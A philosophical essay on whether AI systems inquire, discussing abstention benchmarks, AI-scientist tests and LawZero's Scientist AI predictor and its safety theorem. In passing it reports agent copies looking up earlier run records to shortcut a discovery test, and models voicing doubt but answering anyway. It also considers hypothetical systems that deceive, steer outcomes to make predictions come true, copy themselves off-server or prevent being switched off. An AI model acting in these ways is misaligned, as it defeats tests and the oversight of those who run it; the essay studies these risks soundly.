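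So the low rates of asking seem to come largely from a habit that earlier training rewarded and other training can change. One way to make a system ask more is to reward it for gaining information, sometimes called a curiosity reward. This training doesn't settle whether the model is curious, since a child whose parents praise her questions may also come to care about the answers. Nor can we tell from how often the model asks whether it has an intrinsic desire to know, which Haziza would look for, or a plan to reach a settled attitude, which Daniel Friedman would look for.

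### Declining to answer

A vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give her. The chatbot can't work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as they stand. Some leave out necessary details, as the owner's does. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern something nobody knows or events after a model's training. A model "abstains" if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by saying it doesn't know, pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

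AbstentionBench, published in June 2025, tested whether 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 would abstain from answering questions that can't be answered reliably. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknown facts to almost none on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size hardly mattered, since versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

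Models with extra training in reasoning abstained less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that write out their reasoning before answering with the models they were built from. The reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions but abstained 24% less often on average. Sometimes they invented the missing details, and at other times they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that such models show internal signs that a problem can't be solved but don't indicate this in their answers.

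These cases separate suspending judgment from abstaining, which is only a feature of a system's output. If a model's internal states mark a problem as unsolvable but it still prints a number, counting its abstentions will miss whatever neutrality it has. The count could also credit a model with neutrality it lacks. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to write exactly "I don't know" when it should abstain. Such a model might be neutral about a question it has considered, or it might only be producing the output that training rewarded.

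A fair test of abstention also needs answerable questions, because a model that always wrote "I don't know" would abstain on every unanswerable one. The evaluation in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* uses 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, about 45% of which are unanswerable.

AbstentionBench's scores are for models that companies have since replaced. *PhantomBench* (June 2026) describes more recent work as consistent with the finding that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining. But reasoning itself may not be the cause. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward can reduce the problem.

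*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates questions that nobody could answer from those that a particular model can't answer. An inquirer who lacks a fact that someone else has should ask or look it up, but if the question has no answer, she should drop it or ask a better one. A score that counts "I don't know" as correct in both cases doesn't show whether a system can tell which response is needed.

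### Choosing experiments

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can decide what experiment to try next without a list of options. It uses 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from ours. In some, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, and in another the force between particles regularly changes direction. The model places test particles anywhere, receives slightly inaccurate measurements of their paths and uses these to plan the next round. At the end it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how new particles will move. It passes only if the predictions are accurate and the explanation closely matches an expert's description.

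In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds within five attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 8. Their pass rates on a single attempt were 26% and 22%. The best models with freely available weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, passed 2 worlds within five attempts.

Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which a computer placed the particles at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the experiments themselves, so their choices were useful. The freely available models did about equally well either way, which suggests that their choices were little better than random.

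GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. Its pass rate stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, although its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5.5 settling early on one kind of law and then adjusting the numbers in it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving up to the maximum of 16 rounds. The two models' average explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, are too close to show which explains better, and another Claude model did the scoring. The difference in how they used extra rounds is more informative because it suggests that a system can keep getting more accurate without questioning the idea behind its predictions.

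In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) gave models more freedom in a test for ARIA, a British research funding agency. In their system, Albert, one copy of a model proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test and when to stop, and a third runs the experiment. Albert works in five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules. In June 2026 it found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither model found more than three rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. These results are the best of three runs, and wrong rules were not penalised, so the scores favour bold guessing.

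Some copies also looked for records of earlier runs instead of experimenting. That is a sensible way to get an answer, but it spoils a test of discovery, so Rowstron and Chadha blocked it.

They also had Albert mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, with a penalty for each experiment after the fifteenth. When the models could write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. As with Nora's search for her keys, an inquirer can reach a better answer without inquiring better when each step has a downside.

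### Who sets the question

In all these tests, people set the main question. The systems choose only smaller questions that help answer it, such as whether an animal has gills or how a particle will move from a given spot.

Recent automated research divides the work in a similar way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The system did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of its results. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

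This doesn't show that the systems aren't inquiring. Daniel Friedman's disenchanted scientist also works on a question someone else assigned, and she counts as an inquirer because she intends to answer it. OpenAI's statement also doesn't show that its systems couldn't choose good questions, since it describes how the company organises its work.

These tests leave out the earliest part of Jane Friedman's timeline of inquiry, when a question occurs to someone and they decide whether to pursue it. To test that, researchers would have to give a system instruments and time but no question, then judge what it chose to investigate. They would need a standard for which questions are worth asking, because accurate answers wouldn't show that a question was worth asking.

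## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to want nothing, 2025–2026

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, thinks it will be dangerous to train very capable systems with rewards, as developers did with the language models in those tests. His concern is that a system that pursues outcomes may deceive people or resist being shut down. He and LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director, propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without preferring one outcome over another.

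### Weighing theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described a design with two parts. A "world model" generates theories that would explain the observations it is given. An "inference machine" uses those theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is right.

The world model weights all the theories by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in, rather than settling on one. Suppose a beekeeper's hives are dying, and the only theories are that mites are killing the bees, with a starting weight of 0.6, and that a pesticide is, with a starting weight of 0.4. The beekeeper then learns that the deaths began a week after a neighbour sprayed his field. That timing had a probability of 0.2 if the mite theory is true and 0.3 if the pesticide theory is. Multiplying each weight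 by the matching probability gives 0.12 for both theories, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives each a weight of 0.5. The starting weights are called the "prior", and the revised ones the "Bayesian posterior".

To answer a question, the inference machine averages the theories' predictions. Suppose treating a hive for mites would have a 0.9 probability of saving it if the mite theory is true, and 0.2 if the pesticide theory is true. If each theory has a weight of 0.5, the answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. A real system would have too many theories to calculate the average exactly, so a neural network would approximate it.

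The theories and their weights determine one correct probability for every question. Bengio and colleagues consider this a safety feature, because a system with only one correct output has no room to choose an answer based on the effects it would have. An approximation leaves some room, and much of their later work examines how that could go wrong.

Bengio and colleagues also claim that designing good experiments doesn't require human-like agency, because one can turn probabilistic predictions into experimental designs. For example, if the beekeeper treats one hive for mites and it recovers, the weight of the mite theory rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. If the hive dies, the weight falls to 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11. Under the squared-error rule, treating the hive lowers the expected penalty for a credence in the mite theory from 0.25 to about 0.13. Weighing the honey would leave the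 weights at 0.5 if both theories predict the same amount. An ordinary program could get these probabilities from the inference machine and rank treating a hive above weighing the honey, but someone would still have to tell it that the question is what is killing the bees.

They expected Scientist AI to help human scientists, to check the actions that other AI systems propose, and eventually to help people build more capable AI safely. The full design would take time, so in the short term they planned to adapt an existing language model to check those actions.

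### Three components of agency

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and to favour behaviour that leads to them, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three.

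LawZero wants its system to be as intelligent as possible, but limits its affordances and goal-directedness. It limits affordances by having the central component output only probabilities, and goal-directedness mainly through the way it plans to train that component. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said the design eliminates goal-directedness, but the overview claims only a "marked lack" of it.

The overview counts a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. By this test, a program that learns to sort pictures into categories has no goal if its developers score it in the usual way, but it has a preference if they give one category double weight. Such a preference involves much less than the partial plan that Daniel Friedman means by an intention.

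### Recording who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed version, which begins with the training data. Human writing contains many false claims, and people write to persuade, flatter or entertain. A system that learns to continue such text may learn to imitate those aims.

Their remedy is to rewrite the data before training, which they call "contextualization". Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements are recorded as facts, and nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025. "Hello!" becomes the fact that someone said hello. Fornasiere and colleagues point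 out that if people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a system trained on such records would learn more about those people without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape.

Bengio and colleagues specify what this rewriting has to achieve but don't give a finished procedure. Deciding what counts as a fact may also be harder than the rule suggests. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although it is a conclusion from many studies, not a measurement or a proof. Someone will have to decide which well-supported conclusions the system should take as given and which it should evaluate.

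### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component of the 2026 design is the Predictor. It takes a statement, with or without context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's example, it returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

The Predictor's developers would train a neural network, starting from random settings, until its outputs come close to the Bayesian posterior on the rewritten data. The prior favours causal theories with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest" when its outputs depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model it is, and not on their possible effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or it may have had too little computing power.

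A quick answer from the network may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions, so a second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements relevant to the question. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a proof sketch. For the dying hives, they might include "the hives have mites" and "the spray is toxic to bees". The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages its answer over several such sets. People can read the statements to see what an answer was based on.

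The Predictor evaluates whether the Explainer's proposals are true. Fornasiere and colleagues call the Predictor the "estimator" and the Explainer the "generator". They say the generator may even produce misleading arguments, provided that a neutral estimator evaluates them. They compare this to checking a proof, which doesn't require trusting its author.

The Explainer does have to follow one rule during training, which is that whenever the data show that someone made a claim, it must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations. This is meant to help the Predictor learn facts that nobody measured directly. If a chemical is poisonous, that one fact can explain reports from many people in many languages. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts about the world will usually explain what people say better than other statements do. That is plausible for poisons but less so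 for popular myths, which spread mostly because people repeat them. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor answers consistently when the same claim is worded differently.

### Training that ignores consequences

Even an accurate predictor could have a reason to interfere with the world. LawZero imagines a Brazil player trying to predict the result of his own World Cup match. He can be sure of being right if he predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly. Carr's biologist improves her accuracy in the same way when she burns a patch of plants to make its future easy to predict.

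To remove this incentive, LawZero requires the training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its outputs bring about. The developers score each version only against a fixed set of data. They may not release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, since that version might have done better by influencing events. They may add what happens after a release to the data for a later Predictor, but only as ordinary records.

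The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own outputs if a query is about them. Suppose customers will withdraw their money from a bank if they hear that it is likely to fail. The system can consider what would happen if it announced a probability of 0.05 or 0.9. Either forecast might prove accurate, because the first would keep the customers calm and the second would start a run on the bank. Ordinary program code, rather than the Predictor, chooses between them by following written rules that people can inspect, and those rules may favour the safer forecast.

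Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a kind of symmetry. If two futures are indistinguishable under the prior, training shouldn't favour a Predictor for bringing about one rather than the other. In their example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, partly in response to the announced prediction. A Predictor that treats up and down as mirror images can't always steer the number to 5, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. It could, however, steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore doesn't exclude every kind of steering, and it doesn't cover futures that the past has already determined.

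### When the system withholds an answer

The scaffold is the code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate how likely a harm named by the designers would be with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the risk by at least a set amount, the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number.

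In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.55. The guardrail estimates a 0.3 chance that releasing that number would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds it. The formal rule instead compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 0.01, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, from 1:99 to 3:7.

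So "noprediction" doesn't mean that a question is open. The system would return 0.5 if asked about a fair coin, and it would withhold its answer about the toxin even if it were certain that the method worked. In AbstentionBench, by contrast, a model is supposed to decline because it has no reliable answer.

Bengio and colleagues recommend caution about uncertain answers in safety-critical uses, where they prefer abstention if the Predictor's approximation may be poor. They also describe a way of using the Predictor that returns "Unknown" unless the probability is close to 0 or 1. This resembles the view of suspended judgment as middling credence, which Jane Friedman rejected. But their formal rule for "noprediction" depends only on predicted harm.

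The rule also assumes that silence is the safe choice. If a doctor needs to know whether two medicines are dangerous together, withholding the answer could hurt someone. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### The safety theorem

The main result of the 2026 paper is about the risk that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to a server that its operators don't control. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place would raise the probability of that event by more than an agreed amount, compared with never releasing an answer.

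Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their outputs are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem says that, at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band, and training multiplied that share by at most 100, the probability would be at most one in ten million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, and it doesn't show that the share or the multiplier is small. If their product, C × R, were 1 or more, the theorem wouldn't rule out any probability.

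Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with the guardrail wrongly approving 100 important replies to each. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

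It is hard to believe that the mistakes would be independent, though, because neural networks apply what they learn to similar cases. A single wrong generalisation about lonely people might produce all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous. They expect it to be rare because it would tend to conflict with other statements that the Predictor has to get right, and whether they are correct matters much more than the algebra.

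They think C is small because of consequence-invariance. If training never rewards harmful effects, it doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. It might still favour them by accident, if some feature that makes a Predictor easier to train is also common among the dangerous ones. Researchers could test the claim that R is small by training many Predictors and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

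For the whole system to be safe, the prior and the data must also not have been designed to steer the system towards harm, and the posterior must be safe to use with the guardrail. Even a perfect approximation of the posterior could fail to recognise a hazard if the data contain nothing about it.

The theorem is about hidden goals in a single Predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, queries written to trick the system, or interactions between several Predictors. Bengio and colleagues also don't claim to have ruled out knowledge in the network that it can't express in words.

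They also leave out agents built on top of the Predictor. In 2025 they warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety paper, describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. The safety of such agents would need a separate argument, even if the Predictor inside them wanted nothing.

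### What LawZero says about inquiry

LawZero compares the Predictor to a network of theories that people can query, and says it "is not really a scientist" despite the name Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues say that an estimator alone lacks much of what scientific inquiry needs, including the ability to generate hypotheses, examine explanations, and "come up with insightful questions and identify meaningless ones".

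They add the generator to supply what is missing. But in the 2026 paper, the Explainer proposes statements that help with a query it has already received. These could include hypotheses about why the hives are dying. It is less clear how the Explainer would come up with a question nobody had asked.

The system also doesn't look for evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist might look for an experiment to decide between them, but Scientist AI averages over both. It has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", they write, and users have no way to give it one. If someone asked whether treating a hive for mites would save it, the system would keep answering 0.55 until it was given new evidence, even though treating a single hive would be very informative.

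This seems to conflict with the 2025 claim about designing experiments, and with LawZero's expectation in its press release that Scientist AI will speed up research. The statements are compatible if the Predictor and Explainer lack the drive, and people or the scaffold decide which experiments to run. Bengio and colleagues reply similarly to the objection that a competitive AI system would have to run experiments and ask targeted questions. They assign any agency this requires to people or to scaffold code that people can check. The scaffold could search documents, consult databases or run simulations, then pass the results to the Predictor as context.

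They allow the system to use such tools only if doing so reduces the Predictor's approximation error on the current query. Read strictly, this rule permits a simulation that helps the Predictor work out what its data already imply. It doesn't clearly permit treating a hive, which would produce new data, so the beekeeper might have to decide on that test and carry it out herself.

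## Whether a predictor without curiosity can inquire

Suppose the beekeeper's two theories still have a probability of 0.5 each: theory A, that mites are killing her bees, and theory B, that a pesticide is. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, Scientist AI would not look for evidence to break the tie.

That is close to saying that the system doesn't inquire. But the designers of Scientist AI don't define inquiry, their system has several parts, and people will be using it. Only the first row of this table reports the designers' claims. The other rows are inferences from the conditions that each account of inquiry sets, because the philosophers who gave those accounts weren't writing about Scientist AI.

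| Account | Predictor alone | Predictor, Explainer and scaffold | Researchers using the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero's own description | Lacks much of what inquiry needs | Can generate hypotheses, but has no drive to look for evidence | Supply any agency, themselves or in code they can check |
| Having the question open | No | Only if code can hold a question open | Yes |
| Asking the question | No | Possibly, when the scaffold consults a database | Yes, even if they only send queries |
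| Constitutive aim | Perhaps, but only into how probable an answer is | Perhaps, where existing data can settle the question | Yes |
| Guided process | No | Only if code can have a questioning attitude | Yes, if they gather or evaluate evidence |
| Question-directed intention | No | Only if code can have an intention | Yes, once they act on it |

### The Predictor alone

On most of these accounts, something like curiosity about a question or a plan to answer it keeps a person inquiring, which is why a physicist can still be inquiring at lunch. The Predictor has no equivalent, and it keeps no memory between queries, so after it answers one about the hives, nothing in it marks the matter as unfinished.

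Memory can't be the whole difference, since a person with severe amnesia can look for her glasses for a minute before she forgets what she was looking for. During that minute, she opens drawers because she wants to find them. The Predictor estimates a probability in the same way whatever the query is about, and then stops.

Kelp's account is the most favourable to the Predictor, because it allows an automatic process to aim at settling a question. But the developers train the Predictor to match the probabilities that a fixed set of data supports, not "to resolve uncertainty any further than that", as Bengio and colleagues put it. If the data leave A and B tied, the Predictor has done all it was trained to do when it outputs 0.5, but someone trying to settle what is killing the bees would not have succeeded yet.

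A defender could say that the Predictor settles a different question, namely how probable theory A is given the data. A statistician who assesses a closed case file for a court does something similar, and she is inquiring into how strong the evidence is. This is the best case for the Predictor alone, but it depends on Kelp's idea that an activity can have an aim even if its performer has none. The Predictor is also still not part of the inquiry that matters to the beekeeper.

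### Choosing between two experiments

The beekeeper could do either of two experiments. In experiment 1, she counts the mites in a sample of bees, and a heavy infestation counts as a positive result. In experiment 2, she checks her records to see whether the hives in the shade died first, which is slightly more likely if mites are to blame.

We can measure her uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If theory A has probability p and theory B has probability 1 − p, her uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p = 0.5. The expected gain from an experiment is how much she can expect it to reduce her uncertainty.

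| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result if A is true | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Probability of a positive result if B is true | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Probability of A after a positive result | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Probability of A after a negative result | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Uncertainty left after either result | 0.469 bits | 0.993 bits |
| Expected gain | 0.531 bits | 0.007 bits |

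Experiment 1 is far better. Even if the beekeeper could repeat experiment 2 with independent results, she would need to do it at least 74 times to expect to learn as much.

The Predictor can supply every probability in this calculation. Two queries give the probabilities of the theories, four more give the probabilities of a positive result under each theory, and a few lines of code combine them. But these numbers alone won't lead anyone to count the mites.

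Someone first has to care which theory is true, because the Predictor would supply equally good numbers for two theories about why the neighbour painted his fence green. Even after someone settles on a question, a gain of 0.531 bits gives that person a reason to choose experiment 1 only if they want the answer. If the company that makes the pesticide wanted the doubt to continue, it could use the same table as a reason to fund experiment 2.

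The beekeeper also has to weigh the gain from each mite count against the bees killed by the alcohol wash, and decide when to stop. After one positive result, theory A has a probability of 0.9, and a second count has an expected gain of about 0.21 bits. After two positive results, the probability is about 0.988. The expected gain from another count is then smaller, but it never reaches zero, so she can't learn from the calculation when she knows enough.

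### A probability of 0.5 as an open question

One reply is that the Predictor already has the question open, because having a question open just is giving two answers equal probability. Daniel Friedman offers some support in *Intentions and Inquiry*, where he says that a middling credence isn't a settled attitude. But both an inquirer who hasn't finished and someone who has never started may have a credence of 0.5.

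Ross (2020), in *How intellectual communities progress*, describes a community of researchers who have formulated an interesting question and begun to investigate it, but are all still neutral about the answer. Then, for social reasons, they all stop working on it and forget about it. Ross thinks the community has gone backwards. Its confidence in each answer hasn't changed, so it must have lost something else, and Ross says it has stopped wondering.

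Besides, if a probability of 0.5 were enough to make a question open, the Predictor would have far too many open questions. Bengio and colleagues define its language to include a further statement about each binary digit of every answer the system might release. The Predictor might well give 0.5 for the twentieth digit of an answer that nobody will request, but it would be strange to say that it was wondering about that digit.

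### Whether a query lends the system a question

Perhaps the Predictor gets its question from the person who queries it. Many philosophers think that asking a question means expressing curiosity or a similar attitude and directing the hearer to supply the answer. Habgood-Coote (2025) gives three counterexamples in *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*. A teacher who asks her class for the capital of Mali already knows it. Frederick Douglass asked an audience in 1852 what the Fourth of July was to an American slave, and then answered the question himself. When David Hilbert put unsolved problems to a congress of mathematicians in 1900, he didn't expect anyone there to have the solutions. Habgood-Coote concludes that to ask a question is to propose a shared intention that the hearer, the speaker or both will answer it.

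Such a proposal doesn't require curiosity. In one of his examples, two employees of a carpentry workshop are looking at some planks, and one asks whether they are the right length. The two may not care about the answer, because they are only doing their jobs, and they could reasonably forget it once they have told their boss. So if the Predictor could accept such a proposal, its lack of curiosity wouldn't prevent it from sharing the beekeeper's question.

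But a shared intention commits the people who have it. Habgood-Coote compares asking a question with telling someone to pass the salt. A speaker who then knocked the salt out of the other person's hand would deserve criticism. Suppose a colleague had agreed to help the beekeeper find out what was killing her bees, and knew that a mite count would probably settle the question. If the colleague said only "fifty-fifty", she would be letting the beekeeper down. The Predictor gives the same answer without failing at anything, which suggests that it never took on the commitment.

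One could say instead that the query gives the Predictor a question only while it is computing. This is more plausible when the Explainer is also running, because the Explainer proposes statements about mites and sprays only when they bear on the query. But a question that lasts only until the output is produced can't lead anyone to do experiment 1. Habgood-Coote's account fits the beekeeper and a human colleague much better. If they agree to find out what is killing the bees, either can consult the Predictor as part of the plan.

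### Putting the goal into code

The scaffold could hold the question instead, since that is where Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs. A program for the beekeeper could follow these steps:

1. Store the question of whether A or B is true, with a target such as a probability of 0.99 for one of them.
2. Get a list of possible experiments from the Explainer.
3. Get the probabilities from the Predictor and calculate each expected gain.
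4. Remove any experiment that the guardrail predicts will be too harmful.
5. Send the best remaining experiment to a person or a robot, and add the result to the context.
6. Repeat until the probability reaches the target or the money runs out.

This program would choose experiment 1, and three independent positive results in a row would take it past its target. Daniel Friedman identifies intentions by what they do, and the stored question does much of what an intention does. It stays in place between steps, so the program could resume after a power cut. It also determines what the program does next and stops having any effect once the program has its answer.

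An intention also affects a person's other plans, but the beekeeper's program has no other plans, and it doesn't rely on its answer afterwards as someone with a settled attitude would. But a larger program could divide one laboratory's time among twenty questions, cancel conflicting experiments and use its earlier answers in later work. Anyone who denied that this program was inquiring would have to say that inquiry requires more than performing the right functions, perhaps understanding or consciousness.

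A more modest objection is that the goal belongs to whoever wrote the program, just as an alarm clock doesn't itself intend to wake anyone. If a mite count came back as minus four, the beekeeper's program would pass it on, as the bored technician's colleague would, unless someone had programmed it to check for errors. But it could check by querying the Predictor for the probability that the counter was faulty, and then it would behave more like the technician. So this test doesn't clearly show that code can't inquire, and it suggests that programs can come closer to inquiring by degrees.

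The Predictor and Explainer may need less help from the scaffold to meet Drucker's account of wondering, which doesn't require the wonderer to want anything. By working through proof sketches for a conjecture, much as a person thinks through a puzzle, they can improve on the Predictor's first estimate. They can do this because the data already imply the answer and the system only needs more computing time. More thinking wouldn't help them decide between A and B, because the data support both equally.

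### Optimisation and norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems produced by optimisation can't respond to norms, including norms of inquiry. If this is right, a program that relies on such systems might satisfy the norms of inquiry but could never follow them.

In Sarma's view, a system needs two capacities to respond to norms. It must treat some boundaries as fixed, so that no amount of some other good can make up for crossing them, and it must have an alarm that stops it when it is about to cross one. The alarm can't depend on the system's own reasoning, because a system that reasons badly is unlikely to notice its own mistakes. Adding a second process to check the first wouldn't solve this, since a third would then have to check the second.

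Sarma says that chatbots trained on human ratings have neither capacity, because their training combines accuracy, politeness and everything else into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. In research, it might end an investigation early to please the people who commissioned it.

That example doesn't apply to the Predictor, whose training includes no user ratings. Sarma means the conclusion to cover every system in which maximising some objective determines each step. But the Predictor doesn't maximise anything when it answers a query, since its developers used optimisation only to train it.

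Sarma relies on much the same distinction to explain why humans can respond to norms. Evolution selected our brains for reproductive success, but the resulting mechanisms don't calculate how many descendants an action will produce. The same could be true of a trained network, and Sarma doesn't give a convincing reason why optimisation should govern how the network works when it only shaped our brains. This is the most serious problem for the argument, and it also affects Sarma's claims about chatbots.

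Sarma also leaves open whether a system could respond to norms if some of its parts don't optimise. The scaffold is one such part. Sarma would probably call it external management, like safety filters, and the guardrail compares a probability with a limit, which isn't the required sort of alarm. But the scaffold is external only if we don't count it as part of the system, and LawZero designed it to be part of it.

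According to Sarma, observers can show that a system lacks the necessary mechanism but can never show that it has the mechanism. If so, no artificial system could pass the test, however it behaved. The evidence that a system lacks the mechanism consists of failures that are also common among people, such as ending an inquiry early to please someone.

Finally, Sarma's first condition doesn't suit many norms of inquiry, because they are about trade-offs. Nora searches well when she balances how likely each place is against how long it takes to look there. If she treated thoroughness as a boundary she could never cross to save time, she would keep looking in places that weren't worth checking.

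### The research community and its instrument

If the people using the system inquire, it may not matter whether any part of the system does. Sarma observes that a microscope contributes to a diagnosis but the doctor bears all the responsibility for it, and the Predictor could play a similar part in research. Someone who only sent it queries would barely be an inquirer, like Bud with his wearable device. But Bud's device always has the answer, while the Predictor will sometimes return 0.5 and leave the researcher with more to do.

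Much research is the work of many people, and Ross treats the whole community as the inquirer. A group can know things through the members it delegates to, as when a police department knows who committed a crime because its detectives know. A community may even have settled a question when no living person knows the answer. In Ross's example, Professor Plum publishes a study of how far male midges fly to find food. Some years later she has died, and everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Ross argues that the question is still settled because the next biologist who needs the answer can look it up.

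The Predictor could be a very good archive of this sort, since it could draw on thousands of forgotten studies. Jennifer Lackey objects that an archived result only puts a community in a position to know something. It seems unwise, for example, to prescribe a drug because a study that nobody remembers found it safe. The objection is stronger against the Predictor, because Plum's paper states a conclusion that reviewers checked, whereas the Predictor gives an answer only if someone thinks of the right statement to enter. If nobody does, the answer is no more useful to the community than the theorems of Ross's three logicians, who told no one about their work and had their laptops with them when they died in a balloon accident.

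Ross identifies three ways a community can make progress before it knows the answer. It can begin to wonder about an important question, gather evidence, or become more confident in the right answer. When Galileo published his evidence in 1610 that the Moon has mountains, astronomers were too divided to share a belief about whether it did, but Ross thinks they had made progress in all three ways. The Predictor could make old evidence easier to use and help a community become more confident in the right answer.

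The system can't wonder on a community's behalf. According to Ross, wondering involves formulating a question and making some commitment to inquire into it. The Explainer might help formulate the question, but the commitment would have to come from people, or from code if code can have commitments. Fornasiere and colleagues seem content with this. They say the questions and interests of human life rightly shape science, and that they don't want human scientists to become as detached as their system.

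Ross leaves curiosity out of the account of collective inquiry because it may involve a feeling that groups can't easily have. A community may lack feelings and still inquire, which suggests that a lack of feeling isn't what stops the Predictor from inquiring. Unlike the community, the Predictor isn't committed to answering a question.

### Whether wanting an answer is a dangerous goal

Giving the scaffold a question to pursue also gives it a goal. The beekeeper's program favours futures in which theories A and B are no longer tied. That makes it goal-directed by LawZero's definition, even though it is indifferent to which theory turns out to be true.

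That indifference is the main reason to think the goal is harmless. The program has no stake in the pesticide company's profits or the survival of the bees. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the ideal they train towards as a disinterested scientist who cares only about understanding the world. Some questions also need no new evidence, and a program that spends another hour on a proof has no effect on the world beyond using some electricity.

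But someone has to act to break the tie between A and B. Suppose that in a third experiment the beekeeper sprays healthy hives with the pesticide, and one result has a probability of 0.99 under one theory and 0.01 under the other. The expected information gain is about 0.92 bits, so a program that ranked experiments only by that measure would choose this one and kill healthy bees to find out why others had died. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that informative experiments can be harmful.

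There are less obvious dangers too. If the question is about the future, the program might do best by making the future easier to predict, as Carr's biologist does when she burns the plants. The program can't change what killed these bees, because that has already happened, but it could still benefit from getting a larger budget or stopping the beekeeper from switching it off halfway through.

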